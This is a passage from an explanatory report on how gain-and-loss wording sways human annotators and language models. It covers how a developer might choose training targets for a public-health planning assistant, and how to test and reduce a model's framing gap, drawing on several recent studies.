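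The danger is that the assistant learns to ask when the answer is clear. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that people switch to the sure option at 175 survivors in the gain frame and at 225 in the loss frame. The developer could then set these targets:

- If the sure option saves more than 225 people, recommend it.
- If it saves fewer than 175, recommend the gamble.
- If it saves between 175 and 225, explain the disagreement and ask.

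An official who asks about a sure option that saves 300 people would then get a direct recommendation, whichever frame the question used. For numbers within the range, the official might be as sensitive to wording as the annotators, so the reply needs the same precautions as the annotators' questions. It should give complete descriptions in varied order.

Sometimes nobody can answer in time, so the department should choose a fallback rule in advance, such as taking the programme with more expected survivors and always making the same choice in a tie. This rule may not match what every official would want, but it would avoid the pair of choices that left two regions with ten fewer survivors whatever happened.

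### Who decides what counts as an error

When Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker corrected health valuations, they assumed that expected utility theory is the right standard for decisions under uncertainty. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, asks for whom it is the right standard. The theory requires a person's choices to fit some consistent ranking, but many rankings satisfy it, and it doesn't identify which one is the person's true preference.

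Sugden gives the example of a prize winner who can choose between €100 for certain and an even chance of €250 or nothing. The winner can think of both amounts as gains, or think of the €100 as already won and the gamble as a risk of losing it. Sugden thinks neither view is correct or incorrect. If the winner chooses differently depending on the view, it would be a mistake to say that one choice shows a true preference and the other a bias.

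Sugden distinguishes two ways to understand a correction. Debiasing is meant to uncover what people really want. Regularisation constructs a consistent measure that stays broadly in line with people's choices, because a public body needs consistent rules. It doesn't imply that the respondents made errors, and it requires decision makers to state their own value judgments openly. Sugden reconstructs the case for regularisation sympathetically but doesn't endorse it as his own proposal.

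Regularisation suits the planning assistant because, whether or not the annotators made mistakes, the health department needs a policy that doesn't change when somebody rewords a memo. The department can adopt one rule for both frames, publish the reasons and also show officials the uncorrected answers. The developer shouldn't describe the result as what the public "really" prefers.

This also answers part of the objection that correction is paternalistic because it overrides people's choices for their own good. Sugden points out that health services have to allocate resources somehow, and that consulting citizens about it is the opposite of paternalism. Correcting annotators' answers to the epidemic question does not override their private choices. The objection would be much stronger if the assistant were advising one patient about a risky operation.

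Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would let people's own standards determine what counts as an error. This works for someone who says that wording shouldn't matter and wants to change an answer, but it doesn't resolve disagreements between that person and someone who defends both answers after reflection. For a public programme, the health department is better placed than the developer to settle such disagreements because the public can hold it accountable.

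### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to basing alignment on preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, sometimes cannot rank their options, and change their minds as they learn and reflect. A single reward score also does not record why someone prefers an option, so it is a poor guide to what the person would want in a new situation.

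They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. In their view, a good assistant recognises that some choices are hard and helps the person make an informed choice, without pretending to know which option is better. When people's preferences leave the choice open, this supports having the planning assistant explain the programmes and ask.

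Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a reward model with a single score can work for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, in which people readily weigh their values against each other. They also argue that much training already follows standards for a role, because annotators usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless rather than which outcome they want for themselves.

However, changing the target in this way doesn't remove the measurement problem. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings of reply quality and prompt harmfulness, and people's ideas of good assistance may also depend on wording. To recognise that a choice is hard, the assistant still needs evidence about what people prefer. The developer should therefore test questions about the assistant's role in several wordings, just like questions about the programmes.

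Choosing between two programmes and choosing how an assistant should advise may also call for different answers. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults to judge a decision about a runaway mine train. Different groups evaluated a repairman, a repair robot, a robot programmed by company engineers, or the engineers who programmed it.

Judgments of the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly. But when the description mentioned the engineers, people relied much more on moral rules, whether they were judging the programmed robot or its designers. This suggests that annotators might answer differently when they imagine being the official than when they think about a company that programs the assistant's advice. The result doesn't predict which programme people would want, because the mine train and the epidemic raise different moral issues.

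The developer could ask one group which programme an official should choose, and another which reply the department should have engineers build into the assistant. If the groups disagree, the developer can't tell from Chen and Xie's result which standard to adopt. The second question is closer to the decision the department faces, but the difference is worth reporting before the department approves a target.

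### Matching the target to the diagnosis

The department may need different targets for different questions, and some findings call for new data before any training.

| Diagnosis | Target or next step | What the planning assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| The descriptions leave out outcomes or suggest different facts | Rewrite the question and collect new answers | Gives no recommendation based on the old answers |
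| Some people misunderstood the numbers and changed their answer when they understood them | Use their informed answers | Shows how many of the 600 live and die under each result |
| Most people settle on the same option after comparing both frames | Learn that option for both frames | Recommends it and reports how many people disagree |
| A majority favours one option even if everyone who follows the frame prefers the other | Learn the majority's option, after checking the estimate's assumptions | Recommends it in both frames |
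| People object to causing deaths, whatever the wording | Learn the effect of the causal role and average over the wording | Treats a programme that kills people differently from one that fails to save them |
| Pairs of choices leave fewer survivors in every case | Apply one consistent rule in both frames | Uses the same switching point for every region |
| People understand both frames but still don't rank the programmes | Report the disagreement and ask | Lets the official choose, and uses the published fallback if nobody can answer |
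| The department wants to predict reactions to an announcement | Reproduce each frame's answers | Forecasts the reaction without presenting it as advice |

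## Testing a trained model for dependence on wording

The trained planning assistant may still react to the words "saved" and "die", whatever its training target, because it also learned from a lot of human writing and may not apply what it learned from one set of questions to another. The health department should therefore test it in both frames before officials rely on it.

The basic measure is the framing gap, the share of answers favouring the sure option in the gain frame minus the share favouring it in the loss frame. The gap was 50 percentage points for the 1981 respondents. Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because a tester can put each question in a new conversation, where the model has no earlier answer to repeat.

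### A test procedure

1. Write about 40 scenarios with lives at risk, such as epidemics, floods and contaminated food. Describe both options completely in a gain frame and a loss frame. Include the disease problem but report it separately, because the training data probably contain both the problem and its usual answers.
2. Vary the number of people the sure option saves, so that the two options usually differ in expected survivors.
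3. Swap the order of the options and their labels. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to affect models' answers.
4. Ask each version about ten times, with the same settings and instructions as the assistant that officials will use.
5. Record whether each reply recommends the sure option, the gamble or neither, and save any probabilities the system provides.
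6. Calculate the gap for each scenario and each number of survivors before averaging, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Also measure how often the model gives different answers to the same question in the same frame.
7. Choose the largest acceptable gap before looking at the results.

Testing 40 scenarios in two frames, with five numbers of certain survivors, two orders and 10 repetitions, produces 8,000 answers, or 800 per frame at each number of survivors. If the model chose each option about half the time and all answers were independent, the margin of error for the gap between frames would be about 5 percentage points. The real margin is wider because answers about the same scenario tend to be alike. The tester should estimate it by resampling whole scenarios, and will usually learn more from adding scenarios than from adding repetitions.

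The table shows why the number of people saved for certain should vary. In each row, the gamble has a one-third chance of saving all 600 people.

| Certain survivors | Model that counts expected survivors | Model that always takes the sure option | Model that follows the frame between 175 and 225 | Model that asks the official between 175 and 225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Gamble | Sure option | Gamble | Gamble |
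| 180 | Gamble | Sure option | Depends on the frame | Asks |
| 200 | Tie | Sure option | Depends on the frame | Asks |
| 220 | Sure option | Sure option | Depends on the frame | Asks |
| 580 | Sure option | Sure option | Sure option | Sure option |

A test with only 200 certain survivors would give the second model a perfect score, although it ignores the number of people saved.

### Gaps in six models

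*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports 11,519 choices about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, storm damage to equipment and a wildfire. Each topic appeared in both frames, with the options in random order. In some runs, the model could first open two, three or four of seven information cards about matters such as cost, reliability and side effects. The table gives results for the original wordings and their mirrored versions, with about 120 answers per frame in each condition.

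| Model | Sure option without cards, gain / loss frame | Gap without cards | Gap with 2 cards | Gap with 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

All six models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026. The gap was smaller with cards in 17 of 18 comparisons. But only two of the 18 gaps were acceptable by Chandramouli and Gernand's standard, which required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie within 10 points of zero.

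The cards may also have reduced the gap without making the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the added details count against the gamble. GPT-4.1's gap shrank because it chose the sure option in the loss frame 96% of the time, up from 38%, which could happen if the cards just made the gamble look worse. The format also changed, since models with cards answered in two steps instead of one.

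Even the gaps without cards don't measure the effect of wording alone, because the outbreak scenario has the same incomplete sure options as the original disease problem. The gap without cards also varied across the original wording and two paraphrases, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model.

This was the only scenario about human lives, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o remained most sensitive to the frame in it. When they had cards and read that "400 people will die for certain", GPT-4.1 took the sure option in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. The mention of deaths or the resemblance to the famous problem might explain this, but Chandramouli and Gernand tested neither explanation.

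*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports an even larger difference, from an experiment that gave 82 models two descriptions of a vote. People who choose A always survive, while people who choose B die if too few others choose it. The first description stresses that A is safe. The second states that everyone survives if a majority chooses B, which readers of the first have to work out. The share of answers choosing B rose from 4.3% with the first description to 68.8% with the second. Wang and Zhang call the descriptions logically equivalent, but only the second states the main reason for choosing B. A planning assistant could fail a test whose descriptions have similar omissions, even if it would treat complete descriptions alike.

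### Whether reasoning models are immune

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 language models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* and found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were largely insensitive to gains and losses, unlike conversational models. They suggest, based on comparisons of related open models, that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

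However, their gain and loss versions describe different outcomes. In one problem, the model chooses between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain gain of 3,500. In the loss version, it chooses between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. A model that maximises expected money takes the gamble in the first version, since its expected value of 4,000 is more than 3,500, and takes the certain loss in the second. This reversal gets the highest possible score on Ge and colleagues' measure of consistency, which compares how often a model chooses an option with gains and how often it rejects the same option with losses.

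The result is still encouraging for choices in which one programme has more expected survivors. It is less informative about the disease problem, where calculating the expected numbers doesn't determine which programme to choose.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models, on 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each scenario asks whether someone should take an action, and gives either the chance of success or the chance of not succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 33% of cases when the frame changed, and in 14% of cases in a smaller test with more conversational wording. A model that is insensitive to framing in one kind of task may therefore be sensitive to it in another.

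### Effects that a count of reversals misses

Zhang and colleagues let the models answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Across all seven models, the recommendation changed with the frame in 32.4% of cases, but it reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. The most common change was from "uncertain" in the gain frame to "no" in the loss frame. Random variation explains only a small part of these changes. In the smaller test of three models, repeated answers to the same question disagreed 7% of the time, while answers in different frames disagreed 34% of the time.

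An assistant that sometimes asks the official to decide might never recommend opposite programmes in the two frames, but still ask more often in one than in the other. The tester should therefore compare, between frames, the share of replies that leave the question open as well as the share that choose the sure option.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) shows that the frame can have a large effect even when choices barely change. The researchers gave the disease problem and an edited version of it to Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text, and collected 500 answers for each frame of each version.

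| | Disease problem | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the sure option, gain frame | 100% | 100% |
| Chose the sure option, loss frame | 97% | 100% |
| Change in the gamble's probability from gain to loss frame | +34 points | −11 points |

Judging by its confidence scores, Jev gave the gamble a probability of about 5% in the gain frame of the disease problem and about 40% in the loss frame. Imperatrice and colleagues describe an application that acts on its own only if an option's probability is at least 80%. Using Jev's answers to the disease problem, such an application would usually choose the sure option on its own in the gain frame but refer the decision to a person in the loss frame.

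The two versions also moved the probability in opposite directions. Averaging the two shifts gives about 12 points, which hides both the larger effect in the famous problem and the reversal in the edited one. Many language models don't return probabilities, but a tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times, if the model's settings allow its answers to vary.

### The dispute over exchange rates between lives

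Incomplete questions have also caused a dispute about whether language models value some people's lives more than others'. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as 600 Christians or 500 Muslims being saved from a terminal illness. They used many such choices to estimate a score for each outcome, then calculated "exchange rates", the number of lives in one group that scored the same as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives scored the same as one Japanese life.

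A critic repeated part of the experiment with the published code, but revised the question to include what happened to the other group. In one option, 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, and the other option is the reverse. The table gives the critic's results for the original and revised questions. Even with the original question, the critic's rate for American lives was lower than the paper's.

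| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original question | Question that includes the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but the differences became much smaller. The critic suspected that the original question had led the model to compare two pieces of news instead of deciding whom to save.

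The paper's first author replied that the comparison was meant to be between pieces of news. The model was asked which state of the world it would prefer, without being told that saving one group meant losing the other. Adding the deaths therefore described different states of the world, so the scores could reasonably change. The first author agreed that the paper should have been clearer about this, and reported that letting models reason before answering also brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

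The critic answered that, in that case, the rates don't show how much the model values a life. News that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is good, because the disease is common there. The same news about an American could be worrying, because it might mean an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing American lives less.

If the first author is right, adding the deaths changes the question's meaning, and the original figures don't show whom GPT-4o would save in an emergency. If the critic is right, the two questions mean the same thing, and the figures are unstable. Either way, a rate of six or ten to one is weak evidence about how the model would choose between patients. The remaining differences could be noise or a real preference, so a developer who finds similar ones should repeat the test with complete questions.

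The critic also found that GPT-4o-mini chose $30 over saving a life 68% of the time when saving the life was listed first, but almost never when it was listed second. The first author could not reproduce this and saw the model choose to save the life more than 95% of the time. When the critic stated both consequences of each option, the model chose to save the life more than 99.9% of the time in either order.

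### Reducing the effect

Zhang and colleagues tested the simplest and most promising method in these studies, which is to rewrite each question to include both the chance of success and the chance of failure. This reduced changes of recommendation between the frames from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the disagreement between repeated answers in one frame. Instructing the models to work out both probabilities reduced the changes only to 22.8%. The software around the planning assistant could likewise rewrite every request to include both probabilities before the model reads it. But it would have to extract the numbers correctly, and Zhang and colleagues tested the method on only three models and 32 scenarios, without checking whether the advice was good.

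General instructions can make a model more dependent on wording. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Fragile from 24,070 moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas. They rewrote the dilemmas to emphasise particular values, short-term or long-term consequences, or vivid details. The table shows how often the rewriting changed the decisions of three small open models.

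| Model | No intervention | Instruction to judge objectively | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

With the instruction, the models changed their decisions about as often as if they had tossed a coin each time. Asking them to reason step by step also increased the changes. Hwang and colleagues therefore developed VALIGN, which alters the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside it. VALIGN works in three steps:

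1. It adds an instruction to step back from how the situation is presented and rely on core values.
2. It asks the model what values guide its decisions, extracts a direction from the resulting hidden state, and shifts later hidden states that way.
3. It removes the directions in which hidden states move most when the time horizon or vividness of the text changes.

VALIGN reduced the changes in all three models, though only slightly in Mistral. Ordinary paraphrases changed between 11% and 23% of decisions, so some of the original changes weren't due to framing. Some rewrites may also have given the models new information. For example, one turns "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate", which could reasonably lead to a different decision. The benchmark doesn't test gain and loss wording. Developers who use a model through a company's online service usually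 can't alter its hidden states.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, also altered hidden states and cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. They studied other effects, such as the influence of irrelevant numbers, rather than gain and loss wording. In one model, the intervention lowered scores on tests of other abilities by up to 19 points.

A developer who controls the training can instead train the model on both frames of each question, with the same target answer for both. The developer should keep some scenarios out of the training data to test whether the model learned a general rule or only the training pairs.

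### What a small gap leaves open

A model can be consistent and still give bad advice. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. A model that always takes the sure option has no framing gap, but it would save 20 people for certain rather than take a gamble that saves 200 on average. A model that always gambles would risk everyone's life even when the sure option saves 580. Questions with extreme numbers reveal both problems.

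The model may also have memorised the right response to a well-known problem. In another part of their study, Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. The second can never be more likely than the first. Jev answered the classic version correctly all 500 times and an edited version incorrectly all 500 times. A tester who used only the classic version would have missed these errors, although the results don't prove that Jev had memorised that version.

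A model that passes a test of gain and loss wording may still be sensitive to other changes in wording. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so the phrasing of the question could change the advice even when the physical action was the same. An assistant with this tendency might recommend the same programme under both gain and loss wording, yet reject it when an official asks "Should we do this?" and accept it when asked "Should we refrain?" The tester can check for this by reversing the meaning of "yes", and can use pairs like those of Lee and colleagues to test for a preference for inaction.

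Training a model to ignore the frame could also make it ignore differences that matter. If it learns to give the same answer whenever the numbers match, it may stop distinguishing the floodgate from the boat in the flood example. Suppose it approved the boat plan in 80% of runs and the floodgate plan in 50% before such training, and approved both in 80% afterwards. The framing gap might have disappeared, but the model would also have stopped penalizing plans that cause deaths. A developer whose training target includes that penalty should run these pairs before and after any attempt to reduce the framing effect, and reject a method that removes the penalty along with it.
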